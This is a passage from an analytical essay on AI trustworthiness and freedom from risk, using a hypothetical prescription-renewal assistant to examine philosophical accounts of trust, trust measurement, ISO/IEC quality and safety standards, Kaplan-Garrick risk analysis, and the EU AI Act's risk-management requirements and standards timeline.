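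Katherine Hawley's *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014) added a further condition, which concerns commitment. Trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it, while distrusting them means believing that they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. If there is no commitment, neither word applies. Failing to diagnose a rash is therefore no reason to distrust the prescription assistant, because diagnosing rashes was never its job.

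An evaluator would check different things under each of these accounts. One who agreed with Baier would examine the doctors and the developer rather than the assistant, because they can have goodwill towards patients. One who agreed with Hardin would examine incentives. If the clinic pays the developer for each completed renewal, the developer has a reason to discourage referrals to the doctor. The evaluator could find those terms in the contract, which is much easier to inspect than a language model. One who shared O'Neill's concern would check whether patients have evidence they can use. Hawley's account is probably the easiest to turn into a test, because the clinic can list its commitments about the assistant and count how often it keeps them.

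Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) denies that AI can be trustworthy at all, and criticises the European expert group for suggesting otherwise. His argument goes through three kinds of account:

- On accounts like Baier's, the trusted party must have the right feelings or motives, and AI has no emotions.
- On normative accounts, people must be able to hold the trusted party responsible, and they cannot hold software responsible.
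- On rational accounts, trust is a prediction based mainly on past performance. AI can satisfy this condition, but Ryan thinks it describes reliance and not trust.

He also worries that calling AI trustworthy encourages people to treat it as human and shifts responsibility away from those who build and use it.

One way to resist Ryan's argument is to deny that trustworthiness requires feelings. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion (2023) treat it as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and argue that an artefact can have obligations of a sort because of its function. This fits ordinary talk about trustworthy brakes, but it also means that software whose function is to maximise renewals could count as trustworthy even while harming patients. Jacovi and colleagues, drawing on Hawley, say that people trust an AI system to uphold a "contract", meaning any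 explicit or implicit agreement about what it will do, and that the developer is obliged to keep it. They limit trust to systems that users see as having intentions, and accept that "reliance" may be the better word for other automation.

Much of this dispute is about a word, and settling it would not change the assistant's error rate. Ryan's point about responsibility still matters in practice, because calling the assistant untrustworthy after a wrong dose does not identify who should have tested it. The 2022 vocabulary at least allows "trustworthiness" to apply to organisations as well as products, so a clinic could assess the developer separately from the software.

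### Testing whether trust follows performance

Jacovi and colleagues define an AI model as trustworthy to a contract if it can maintain that contract. A person trusts the model, under the same contract, if they believe it is trustworthy and accept being vulnerable to its actions. The contract needs to be specific. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right only half the time on a two-way choice, but whose errors follow a pattern that an explanation reveals. A user who knows the pattern can trust the model on the cases it gets right. If the prescription assistant were always right about inhalers but very unreliable on skin creams, a pharmacist who knew this could rely on it for inhalers.

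In their terms, trust is warranted if trustworthiness causes it. Suppose patients trust the assistant because its interface is elegant. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so the patients' trust may turn out to be correct. But it would survive a decline in the model, so it is unwarranted. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) uses "appropriate" more broadly and points out that appropriate trust need not be warranted. A test that only checks whether confidence matches performance would not show whether the trust is warranted.

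Jacovi and colleagues propose a procedure that can detect it:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change its real trustworthiness, for instance by handicapping it or by secretly replacing it with something that is always right.
3. Measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

An experiment from 2016 comes close to this procedure. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot labelled as an emergency guide lead 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room. The robot performed well for half of them, but for the other half it went into the wrong room and circled before finding the right one. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, and an alarm went off. The robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, although people could have left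 by the door they had come in through. All 26 people followed the robot, including those who had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier.

In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. These results are strong evidence of misplaced reliance but weaker evidence about trust. People in a smoky corridor may follow whatever is brightly lit, and some may have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger. Everybody in the main experiment followed the robot, so it could not show whether those who had seen the robot fail felt less confident. A hidden researcher was also steering the robot, which people took to be autonomous.

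People can also underestimate a system's trustworthiness. Schlicker and colleagues cite research on "algorithm aversion", in which people seem to do this after seeing a system fail. A clinic therefore can't correct its survey results by assuming that patients will be too trusting, or that they will be too wary.

To run the three-step test, a clinic would have to use simulated requests, because it should not handicap a live prescription service to see whether patients notice. But Jacovi and colleagues also insist that trust requires risk, and volunteers with imaginary prescriptions risk little. They looked at the seven datasets in ERASER, a benchmark for research on explaining language-processing systems, and judged that only two or three involved enough effort and danger for questions about trust to be meaningful. They measured effort only by text length, so the count is rough. A simulation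 with realistic records and a pharmacist whose time is at stake might be an acceptable compromise.

### How people infer trustworthiness from cues

Patients can't observe the assistant's trustworthiness directly, so they have to infer it. Schlicker and colleagues compare this to judging a stranger's personality from colourful clothes and talkativeness. People pick up cues, meaning information that seems to bear on the quality being judged, and combine them into an impression. The accuracy of that impression depends on four conditions: the cues must be relevant, so that they vary with trustworthiness, they must be available, and people must detect them and weigh them sensibly.

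The prescription assistant could fail any of these conditions. A warm, chatty manner is easy to detect but irrelevant, because a developer can give it to a bad system as easily as to a good one. The rate of wrong renewals is highly relevant but unavailable if the clinic doesn't publish it. If the clinic publishes it behind a faint link at the bottom of a page, few patients will detect it. A patient who finds that 99.9% of renewals are correct may not know whether that is good for a service that handles tens of thousands of requests.

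Personal experience can be a particularly bad guide to trustworthiness. Schlicker and colleagues report evidence that a few personal experiences seem to influence lay people more than information from large-scale tests. Suppose a clinic's 5,000 patients each make 12 requests a year to an AI assistant, and one request in 1,000 leads to a serious error. The clinic should expect about 60 serious errors a year, but nearly 99% of patients would not experience one. Most would reasonably say that the assistant had always worked well for them. A survey of their confidence could hardly distinguish this assistant from one that made a tenth as many errors.

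Impressions also spread from person to person, which Schlicker and colleagues call propagation. For example, a doctor who has read the developer's brochure might recommend the assistant to a patient, who takes the recommendation as a cue and tells a relative about it. If a clinic surveyed all three and found that they agreed, it might count their answers as three independent pieces of evidence, even though they all came from the same brochure.

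Developers choose many of the cues, so they have some control over how accurate people's impressions are. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, distinguish cues that come from the model or its development, such as performance figures and explanations, from cues that come from outside sources, such as organisations and industry bodies. They suggest testing a cue by changing the quality it is supposed to reflect and seeing whether people's trust changes too. Even an official-looking certificate fails this test if it looks the same on a good assistant and a bad one. Even experienced professionals can be misled. Jacovi and colleagues cite a case in which an interface could make doctors more confident in a tool without making them significantly more accurate.

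### What trust questionnaires can measure

Questionnaires are the obvious way to measure trustworthiness under the 2023 definition, which is about people's confidence. In a common one, published by Jian and colleagues in 2000, people rate twelve statements from 1 to 7. Some statements are favourable, such as that the system is dependable, and others are unfavourable, such as that it is deceptive. The statements are about automation in general, and for years researchers used them for AI without checking that they still worked.

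*To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) reports such a check, an online experiment in which 1,485 people watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy versions of a self-driving car and a chatbot, then filled in the 2000 questionnaire and a newer one designed for AI. The newer questionnaire performed well, while the older one needed changes. The results also supported treating trust and distrust as separate constructs that can coexist. A patient might be impressed by how well the assistant identifies medicines but suspicious about where her record goes. If the clinic reverse-scored her answers to the unfavourable statements and averaged them with the rest, her score would look the same as that of a patient with no strong feelings.

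Researchers can measure people's trust reasonably well and provide evidence that their measures are valid. But *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* distinguishes perceived trustworthiness, which is a person's assessment, from actual trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. In its study, participants watched systems that the researchers had made behave visibly well or badly. Patients rarely get such clear evidence, and even a valid measure of their trust would contain little information about rare errors.

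The results also depend on who answers. Patients who gave up on the assistant may never receive the questionnaire, and those who remain are probably the satisfied ones. The 2023 definition covers stakeholders as well as users, so the clinic should also ask the pharmacist, who sees the mistakes of thousands of patients. If 95% of patients are confident and the only pharmacist is not, the average is high, but the pharmacist's answer deserves far more attention.

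### How researchers use the word

Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, examined how AIES and FAccT, two leading conferences on AI ethics, treat trustworthiness. They searched the proceedings from 2018 to 2025 for the word "trustworthiness", leaving out AIES 2025 because its papers had not yet appeared. They removed extended abstracts, which left 235 papers, and kept the 43 that did more than mention the need for trustworthy AI. They then counted the papers that referred to each of several dimensions, using TS 5723 as their framework.

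| Dimension | Papers out of 43 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 21 |
| Accountability, explainability | 12 each |
| Controllability | 5 |
| Resilience, robustness, security | 4 each |
| Safety, reliability, usability | 3 each |
| Provenance | 2 |

Transparency appeared seven times as often as safety or reliability. This would be a strange order of priorities for the prescription assistant, since a patient harmed by a wrong dose gains little from a clear explanation of it. The counts suggest that people at these conferences associate the word "trustworthiness" mainly with openness. They don't show that researchers neglect safety, because many papers on safe AI appear at other conferences and never use the word. The framework also follows ISO/IEC's list of characteristics less closely than it appears to, because the list doesn't include explainability or provenance.

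Mehrotra and colleagues sorted the definitions in the papers they reviewed into seven themes, including transparency, auditing, the tendency to see AI as human, ethics and technical robustness. They found that researchers often confused measuring trust with measuring trustworthiness. Some papers used rating scales or counted how often people agreed with an AI system's answer, while others used technical measures such as precision. They describe the relationship between the two kinds of measure as theoretically underdeveloped.

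The same confusion appears in *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024), a review of 329 papers, which treats trust as people's willingness to accept AI, believe its suggestions and share tasks with it. This view combines a belief with a decision to use the product. The review also describes distrust as a barrier to the development and application of AI. Distrust is sometimes a barrier, but it can also be sensible, as when a patient refuses to use an assistant that can't read hospital letters. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) describes a common impulse to nudge people into trusting AI, which is the aim O'Neill objected to.

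Mehrotra and colleagues found no explicit attempt in 34 of the 43 papers to verify or validate the treatment of trustworthiness. Miscoding probably doesn't explain the result, since their agreement on a sample of papers rose from 0.62 to 0.91 (where 1 is perfect) after they discussed their differences. Five of the remaining nine papers used surveys, which Mehrotra and colleagues count as verification. A survey is a sensible check on a claim about people's confidence, but accepting one as verification of a claim about what a system can do repeats the confusion that Mehrotra and colleagues criticise in the rest of the field.

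## Freedom from risk and who decides what is acceptable

Patients can report in a survey that they are confident in the prescription assistant and still receive the wrong dose. Freedom from risk concerns the harm itself, but it is still difficult to measure because somebody has to decide which harms to count and what to compare the total with.

### Mitigating risk and tolerating it

The 2011 quality model defines freedom from risk as how far a product or system "mitigates the potential risk" to people's lives, health and economic position, or to the environment. IRIT's *In use qualities from ISO/IEC 25010*, a summary on a French computing laboratory's website, gives three sub-characteristics, for economic risk, health and safety risk, and environmental risk. The 2023 definition, as arc42 reproduces it, still refers to mitigation but adds society, financial values and enterprise activities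 to the things at risk. It names four kinds of freedom:

- from economic risk, which covers finances, efficient operation, commercial property and reputation
- from environmental and societal risk
- from health risk
- from human life risk

Some harms fit these headings badly. If the assistant sends one patient's record to another, the clinic's reputation may suffer, which is an economic risk, and the first patient may become ill with worry, which is a health risk. But none of the four headings clearly covers the loss of privacy itself.

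Safety engineers use a different definition. ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), advises standards committees on how to write about safety. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". Some risk remains in every product after protective measures, and the product is safe if this residual risk is tolerable. The guide discourages using "safe" as a description, because readers may take it as a promise of freedom from risk, and it recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet". For the same reason, "freedom from risk" is a slightly unfortunate name for the SQuaRE characteristic.

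The SQuaRE definition is based on how much risk a product removes, while Guide 51's is based on whether the remaining risk is tolerable. An online appointment calendar removes almost no health risk, because there was hardly any to begin with. Read literally, the SQuaRE definition would give it a low score for freedom from health risk, even though it is safe under Guide 51. A system that prevented nine in ten deaths in a very dangerous job would score well under SQuaRE, but people might still find the remaining deaths intolerable.

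### Mitigation compared with what

An extent of mitigation needs a baseline, and the SQuaRE definitions don't supply one. A natural formula for the share of risk removed is:

share removed = 1 − (harm with the system ÷ harm in the baseline)

Suppose the clinic's patients make 60,000 requests a year, and 60 of those requests end in serious harm when the assistant handles them. The other figures in this table are also invented.

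| Baseline | Serious harms a year | Share of risk the assistant removes |
|---|---|---|
| No repeat-prescription service, so patients must book an appointment | 120 | 50% |
| Staff who handle requests by telephone | 40 | −50% |
| The assistant's earlier version | 90 | 33% |
| The current assistant with its safety checks switched off | 600 | 90% |

The same assistant removes most of the risk, removes some of it, or increases it, depending on the baseline. A developer who wanted a flattering figure could truthfully report a 90% reduction, and a riskier basic design would make the figure even higher. Yet this reading of the definition is plausible, because engineers who talk about mitigating a product's risks often mean the effect of its protective measures.

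The right baseline depends on the decision. A clinic considering replacing its telephone staff should compare the assistant with those staff. A developer deciding whether to release an update should compare it with the earlier version, although even after many improvements to a bad first version, patients may still be worse off than they were with people. Comparing the assistant with no service matters where nobody else is available to do the work.

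Human baselines are also hard to obtain. Few clinics keep a complete record of the mistakes their staff make on the telephone, and nobody can measure those mistakes once the staff have left. *Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* mentions the lack of baseline indicators among the difficulties researchers report in measuring AI quality. A clinic could partly solve this problem by sending a random share of requests to staff for a few months before it decides.

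Even then, the rows of the table contain different harms. Without a repeat service, people are mostly harmed by running out of medicine, whereas with the assistant they may receive the wrong medicine. Adding these up as "serious harms" assumes they are about equally bad.

### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

Before comparing risks, an evaluator needs to know what sort of thing a risk is. Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick (1981), in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that a statement of risk should answer three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer gives a triplet of a scenario *s*, its likelihood *p* and its consequence *x*. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

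R = {⟨s₁, p₁, x₁⟩, ⟨s₂, p₂, x₂⟩, …}

Many people reduce risk to expected harm, the sum of each likelihood multiplied by its consequence. Kaplan and Garrick objected that this treats a likely small harm and an unlikely disaster as the same thing. Suppose assistant A makes scattered errors that send about five patients a year to hospital. Assistant B makes no such errors, but each year there is a 1% chance that a corrupted list of medicines will cause 500 patients to receive wrong doses in the same week and need hospital treatment. The expected harm from B is also five admissions a year (0.01 × 500).

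A hospital can treat five extra patients over a year, but 500 in a week would overwhelm it. B would also appear harmless in most years, so a clinic that counted admissions would probably prefer B to A. Kaplan and Garrick suggested arranging the scenarios by severity and plotting the chance that harm reaches or exceeds each level. This curve would make the difference obvious, because the chance of 100 or more admissions in a year would be practically zero for A and 1% for B.

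A defender of expected harm could reply that the calculation should include any extra deaths caused by an overwhelmed hospital, which would make the expected harm from B higher than from A. This correction is fair and accounts for some of the difference. But people may still think that a disaster that hits a whole town at once is worse than the same number of separate injuries, and somebody has to decide whether to give that preference any weight.

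People usually rely on averages because good and bad luck even out over many cases, but they even out much less when the cases share a cause. Two receptionists at different clinics seldom make the same mistake on the same day, but if 1,000 clinics use the same assistant, one faulty update could reach all of them overnight. The expected number of admissions per clinic would be unchanged, but the worst week would involve half a million patients.

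Both families of standards allow the fuller description. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk as a "combination" of the probability and severity of harm, and a note to the 2011 SQuaRE definition, as IRIT gives it, describes risk as a "function" of probability and adverse consequences. Neither wording requires multiplying the two.

A list of scenarios also leaves out any that nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick added a category for "other" scenarios and gave it a likelihood. This makes the gap explicit, but the likelihood has to come from judgement. The category may also be large for a language model that accepts any sentence a patient can type.

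### Observing something that did not happen

A clinic can observe injuries but can't directly observe freedom from risk. A year without serious harm may mean that the AI assistant is very safe, that the pharmacist caught all its errors, or that the clinic was lucky. Statisticians can calculate how high the failure rate could still be after a clean record, but for rare harms that limit is usually too high to be reassuring unless the record is very long.

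Successful mitigation is just as hard to see. When the assistant stops a dangerous combination of drugs, the clinic has no injury to record. It can count warnings, but some of the patients warned would have noticed the problem themselves or taken both drugs without harm. The number of injuries prevented always depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the warnings.

Near misses are much more common than injuries, so counting them instead seems sensible, but the count depends on how willing people are to report them. If a clinic encouraged its pharmacist to write down every odd prescription renewal, its near-miss count would rise while its patients probably became safer.

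ISO/IEC Guide 51 also acknowledges that "safe" means protected from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm. An assistant could therefore go from safe to unsafe between January and June, with no change in its software or patients, because someone discovered that it misreads a certain kind of hospital letter. Anyone who reports a level of freedom from risk should probably give the date and list the hazards considered.

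### Harms without a common unit

The 2023 model puts money, health, life and society under separate headings but provides no way to weigh them against each other, so a clinic has to do that itself. Suppose a more cautious version of the assistant would prevent two wrong doses a year but refer 3,000 more requests to a doctor, delaying each by a day. The cautious version does less harm overall only if one wrong dose is worse than 1,500 one-day delays. Whichever version the clinic picks, its choice implies a judgment about how the two harms compare, even if everyone there would refuse to write one down.

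Economists put explicit monetary values on reducing the risk of death. If each of 100,000 people would pay €100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay €10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. The method makes choices explicit and consistent, which helps when many small decisions affect lives. But people with little money would pay less for the same protection, which doesn't mean their lives matter less. The method also works best for risks that people already pay to avoid, such as those of dangerous jobs. It is much less clear what anyone would pay to stop a town's patients from gradually losing confidence in their doctors.

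Other people reject exchange rates for certain harms, usually because they regard those harms as violations of rights. They might accept any number of short delays to prevent a death, but refuse to let a clinic sell patient records no matter how much of the money it spent on health. They need a separate limit for each harm, and a combined total would hide the information they want.

If one version of the assistant causes fewer delays, fewer wrong doses and fewer leaks than another, it is safer however the clinic weighs those harms against each other. A clinic that keeps the four kinds of risk separate can spot such cases, and it can see which weighting people disagree about in the remaining ones.

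### Who bears the risk

Total harm can also fall while harm to some people rises. Suppose telephone staff cause 40 serious harms a year, 4 of them among the clinic's 500 patients who write in a second language. A new version of the assistant causes 30, 12 of them in this group. The total has fallen by a quarter, but the risk to these 500 patients has tripled. The clinic saves on salaries and the developer earns its fee, while the patients who bear the extra risk get little in return and may not have been asked whether they accept it.

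A serious argument for the change is that everybody else is twice as safe, and refusing it would mean 18 more injuries among them. The argument is less persuasive because the clinic could keep the telephone line open for patients who have trouble writing, which would give it most of the benefit without the extra harm.

Guide 51 says to identify the likely users, including "vulnerable consumers", and to estimate the risk to each affected group. It does not explain how to weigh one group's losses against another's gains. The 2023 in-use model also covers more than the people who operate a system. *Systems and software engineering* (2023), the ISO/IEC standard that contains the model, notes that information systems can affect organisations and society as well as their direct users.

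Some of these wider effects can't be seen in any single clinic. Certain patients take low doses of antibiotics for months, and each renewal may be reasonable for that patient. If an assistant at 1,000 clinics renewed such prescriptions slightly too readily, it could help resistant bacteria spread and harm people who had never used the assistant. Neither the patients' records nor a clinic's own evaluation would show an error, so someone with data from many clinics would have to look for the effect, and it isn't obvious whose job that is. According to *Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, general-purpose AI causes moral, psychological or social harm more often than physical injury, which suggests such cases won't be unusual.

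### Where value judgements enter

ISO/IEC Guide 51 divides risk assessment into risk analysis, in which people identify hazards and estimate the risk, and risk evaluation, in which they decide whether that risk is tolerable. Experts cannot do the analysis with facts alone, because it also requires some value judgements.

But the analysis already depends on what counts as harm. Suppose the assistant shows a patient's record to a stranger, who closes it at once and forgets it. Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, so by that definition the leak caused no harm. *AI Risk Management*, a draft European standard (prEN 18228) available through iTeh Standards, adds interference with fundamental rights to the definition. A note explains that such interference needs no "material or immaterial detriment whatsoever". Two competent analysts could therefore agree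 on every fact about the leak and still record different amounts of harm.

Analysts make similar choices when they set the severity scale, the baseline and the groups to examine separately, usually before anyone discusses what is acceptable. The only purely factual questions are how often the assistant does a particular thing and what then happens to the people concerned.

The tolerable level is more openly a matter of values. Guide 51 lists several ways to determine it, including the current values of society, the best balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, and cost-effectiveness. These can easily conflict, and the guide doesn't rank them. It also calls for the level to be reviewed when better technology becomes affordable, so an assistant that was tolerable as the best available might stop being tolerable once a rival halves the error rate. Kaplan and Garrick argued that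 nobody should call a risk acceptable in isolation, since a sensible person takes a risk only for some benefit and after considering the alternatives.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, makes acceptable risk a legal requirement. Among the systems it permits, those it classes as high-risk face the strictest rules. The prescription assistant would probably be high-risk, because software that makes decisions about treatment usually counts as a medical device.

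Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues throughout the system's life. The provider (roughly, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name) must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must estimate those that could arise from normal use or foreseeable misuse, and take account of what it learns after the system goes on sale. It must then reduce the risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for those it can't eliminate, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. Guide 51 sets out much the same order because protective devices can fail and people may not follow instructions.

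Article 9 requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who makes this judgement, but the provider must run the risk management process, so the provider judges first. Article 9 also requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, and the provider chooses these metrics and thresholds.

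Article 9 is narrower than SQuaRE's freedom from risk. It excludes purely financial losses and covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. A slow rise in antibiotic resistance caused by many clinics together might well fall outside it.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and the provider must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. A clinic might therefore read that the assistant picks the right medicine in 98% of requests. It would still have to work out whether 98% is appropriate, and whether the other 2% are harmless referrals or wrong drugs.

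The draft risk management standard is meant to help providers meet Article 9. It requires them to set "objective criteria" for acceptable risk but, according to iTeh Standards, "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It uses Guide 51's definition of acceptable risk, which is based on society's current values, but lists the policy for setting the criteria under management responsibilities. The provider's managers would therefore have to work out what society accepts. The draft describes consulting affected people as useful and recognises that advocacy groups and others may represent them. Where a fundamental right is at stake, however, the perceptions of those affected can be taken into account without determining whether the risk is acceptable.

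There are good reasons not to set one acceptable error rate for every AI system in a standard. A rate that is tolerable in software that sorts job applications may not be tolerable in software that renews prescriptions for blood thinners, and the provider knows more about its system than a committee does. But the provider also saves money by setting lenient criteria. A medical device of this sort normally needs approval from an outside assessor, called a notified body, which provides some protection. For most other uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider does the assessment itself.

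### Dates and harmonised standards

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The regulation cites delays in preparing standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities.

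Two other parts of the regulation affect the prescription assistant. The first lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements, including Articles 9 and 15, where a product's own safety law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. The second is a grace period. A provider that lawfully puts one unit of a system into service before the cut-off date can keep supplying the same system without meeting the new requirements until it makes a significant change to the design. Developers often replace the language models inside their products, so the length of the grace period may depend on whether a new language model counts as a significant change.

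Harmonised standards are European standards, written at the European Commission's request, that show providers one way to comply. They are voluntary, but if a provider follows one, authorities presume it has met the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this "presumption of conformity" applies only after the Commission has checked the standard against the Act and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

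In October 2025 the European standards bodies were already late. They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports, and aimed to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The results so far are mixed:

- The quality management standard, EN 18286, is finished. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard in support of the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the Official Journal reference followed on 14 October.
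- The risk management standard is still a draft. It went out for comment in May 2026, and iTeh Standards give a planned publication date of 30 March 2027. Germany's public consultation, as DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows, ended on 11 November 2026.
- The cybersecurity standard, which bears on Article 15, is also a draft that went out for comment in May. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) has a planned date of January 2027.

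The finished standard, EN 18286, covers how a provider organises its work, so a company could follow it without learning how much risk is acceptable. Providers will still have to set that level themselves once the risk management standard is available. If that standard comes out on time and the Commission takes about three months to review it, as it did with EN 18286, providers will have roughly five months to use it before the December 2027 deadline.

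### Whether acceptable risk makes AI trustworthy

The AI Act has a second ambition, which is to promote "trustworthy" AI. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, argue that it confuses trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. They were writing about the Commission's original proposal, but the requirement to judge residual risk acceptable survived in the final law. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

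1. The Act is meant to bring about trustworthy AI and so to encourage people to use it.
2. The condition it imposes on high-risk systems is, in essence, that their risks be acceptable.
3. It therefore treats a system as trustworthy once its risks are acceptable.
4. Trust depends on much else, including people's experience of the institution that uses the system, and it comes in degrees and changes over time.
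5. Systems that comply with the Act may therefore fail to win people's trust, and people may trust systems that don't deserve it.

To support the claim about trust, they reviewed research on AI in the public sector and on trust in institutions. They concluded that the European Union had adopted a simplistic idea of trust, and that it was uncertain whether the Act would create trust among citizens. For example, a notified body could approve the prescription assistant, but patients at a clinic that had lied to them about an earlier mistake would still be right to be wary of how the clinic used it.

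The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the Act treats acceptable risk as enough for trustworthiness. High-risk systems must also meet rules on data, record-keeping, transparency and human oversight, which give people evidence about a system as well as lowering its risk. A defender of the Act could add that lawmakers are entitled to regulate products without trying to change how people feel about them. If patients distrust an assistant because of the clinic's past behaviour, a law on AI products shouldn't have to correct that, and a law designed to raise trust directly would be open to O'Neill's objection that people should trust only what deserves it. On this view, "trustworthy" in the Act loosely means "fit to be on the market", and acceptable risk is a necessary part of that.

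This reply seems right about what the Act's rules do, but less convincing about the name. Suppose two developers sell assistants with the same residual risk, and both have judged it acceptable. One consulted patients before deciding, and it publishes its criteria and explains how it weighed delays against wrong doses. The other keeps its criteria in a file that only the authorities can see. Both could comply with Article 9, but patients have more reason to trust the first developer's judgement. Under the 2022 definition of trustworthiness, which requires a system to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, the second developer would have to let someone besides itself and the authorities check what it meant by "acceptable".

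## What the formulas in the standards count

A developer that publishes its criteria for acceptable risk also needs figures to compare with them, and the SQuaRE standards contain formulas for some of these figures. Most of the formulas are simple fractions, and deciding what to count is much harder than doing the arithmetic.

### From a property to a number

The January 2026 draft on product quality from ISO/IEC splits measurement into five parts. A clinic might fill them in like this for operational domain coverage, one of the draft's safety measures:

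1. The property to quantify is how many of the hazards at the clinic the prescription assistant's design deals with.
2. The measurement method is a check in which a reviewer goes through a list of hazards, reads the design documents and marks each hazard as addressed or not.
3. The quality measure elements are the results: 20 hazards on the list, of which the design addresses 18.
4. The measurement function divides 18 by 20.
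5. The quality measure is the answer, 0.90.

Anyone can check the division, but the count of 18 depends on the reviewer's judgement. According to the draft, a developer has addressed a hazard if hazard analysis can identify it and the safety requirements and design mitigate it, but the draft does not specify how well they must mitigate it. An assistant that refuses to issue a dangerous combination of drugs would get the same credit as one that shows a warning the pharmacist has learned to ignore.

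The draft's definition of a hazard count also leaves unclear whether to count events or conditions. It refers to hazards that "occur within a given period", and its examples include chemical spills, which are events, and fall hazards on building sites, which are conditions that may never hurt anyone. If the assistant confused two drug names 30 times in a month, one reviewer might record one hazard and another might record 30.

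### Eleven measures of safety

The draft has eleven measures for safety, and nine of them are fractions. (Two of the nine count failures and subtract the result from 1, which gives the share of successes.)

| Part of safety | Number of | Divided by the number of |
|---|---|---|
| Operational constraint | Internal hazards under which the product stayed within its safety limits in tests | Internal hazards in the tests |
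| Operational constraint | Operational hazards under which it did so | Operational hazards in the tests |
| Operational constraint | Potential hazards that the design addresses | Potential hazards where the product operates |
| Operational constraint | Scenarios in which the product dealt with a hazard | Scenarios for the hazards on the list |
| Risk identification | Risk scenarios that have test cases | Risk scenarios on the list |
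| Risk identification | Risk scenarios that the product handled | Risk scenarios on the list |
| Fail safe | Scenarios in which a malfunctioning product switched to a safe mode | Risk scenarios on the list |
| Hazard warning | Warnings that came in time | Warnings that should have come |
| Safe integration | Safety functions that pass their tests once the product joins another system | All the product's safety functions |

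A bad system could score well on some of these fractions. If an assistant raised an alarm about every request, the pharmacist would soon stop reading the alarms. The assistant would still score a perfect 1 for hazard warning, because it would give every necessary warning in time and false alarms do not lower the score.

The fail-safe fraction could fall when a system improves. Suppose the list has 40 risk scenarios. The assistant malfunctions in 20 of them, and in 18 of those it switches to a safe mode in which it refers everything to a doctor. Its score is 18/40, or 0.45. The developer then fixes most of the faults, so the assistant malfunctions in only 4 scenarios and switches to the safe mode in all 4. Its score falls to 4/40, or 0.10. Dividing only by the number of scenarios that cause a malfunction would avoid this, giving 0.90 before the repairs and 1 after. This may be the intended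 calculation, but the draft's formula, as written, divides by all the "specified risk scenarios".

ISO/IEC selected the measures in the draft for their "practical value" and graded how strongly it recommends each one. The grades are a committee's opinion about usefulness, not evidence of validity. Of the eleven safety measures, four are "highly recommended" and seven are "recommended". None has the lowest grade, which is for measures of unknown reliability, although safety only became a product characteristic in 2023.

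### A score that falls when the system stays the same

The assistant scored 0.90 because its design addressed 18 of the 20 hazards on the list. If the clinic hired a better team to repeat the hazard analysis, that team might find 30 hazards, 20 of them new. If the design addressed 9 of the new ones, it would address 27 of 40 in total, and the score would drop to 0.675.

The assistant hasn't changed, and patients are as safe as they were the day before, but the clinic now knows more about the hazards. A developer that stopped looking after the first list could truthfully keep reporting 0.90, and would seem safer than a rival that looked harder and reported 0.675. If a clinic chose its supplier by this score, it would give developers a reason not to look for hazards.

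Read literally, the formula divides by all the potential hazards where the product operates, including those nobody has thought of, so it does not have this fault. But nobody can count those unknown hazards, so in practice evaluators have to use a list. Risk identification coverage does not expose a poor search, because it only compares the list of risk scenarios with the test cases. A team that thought of only five scenarios and wrote a test for each would score 1.

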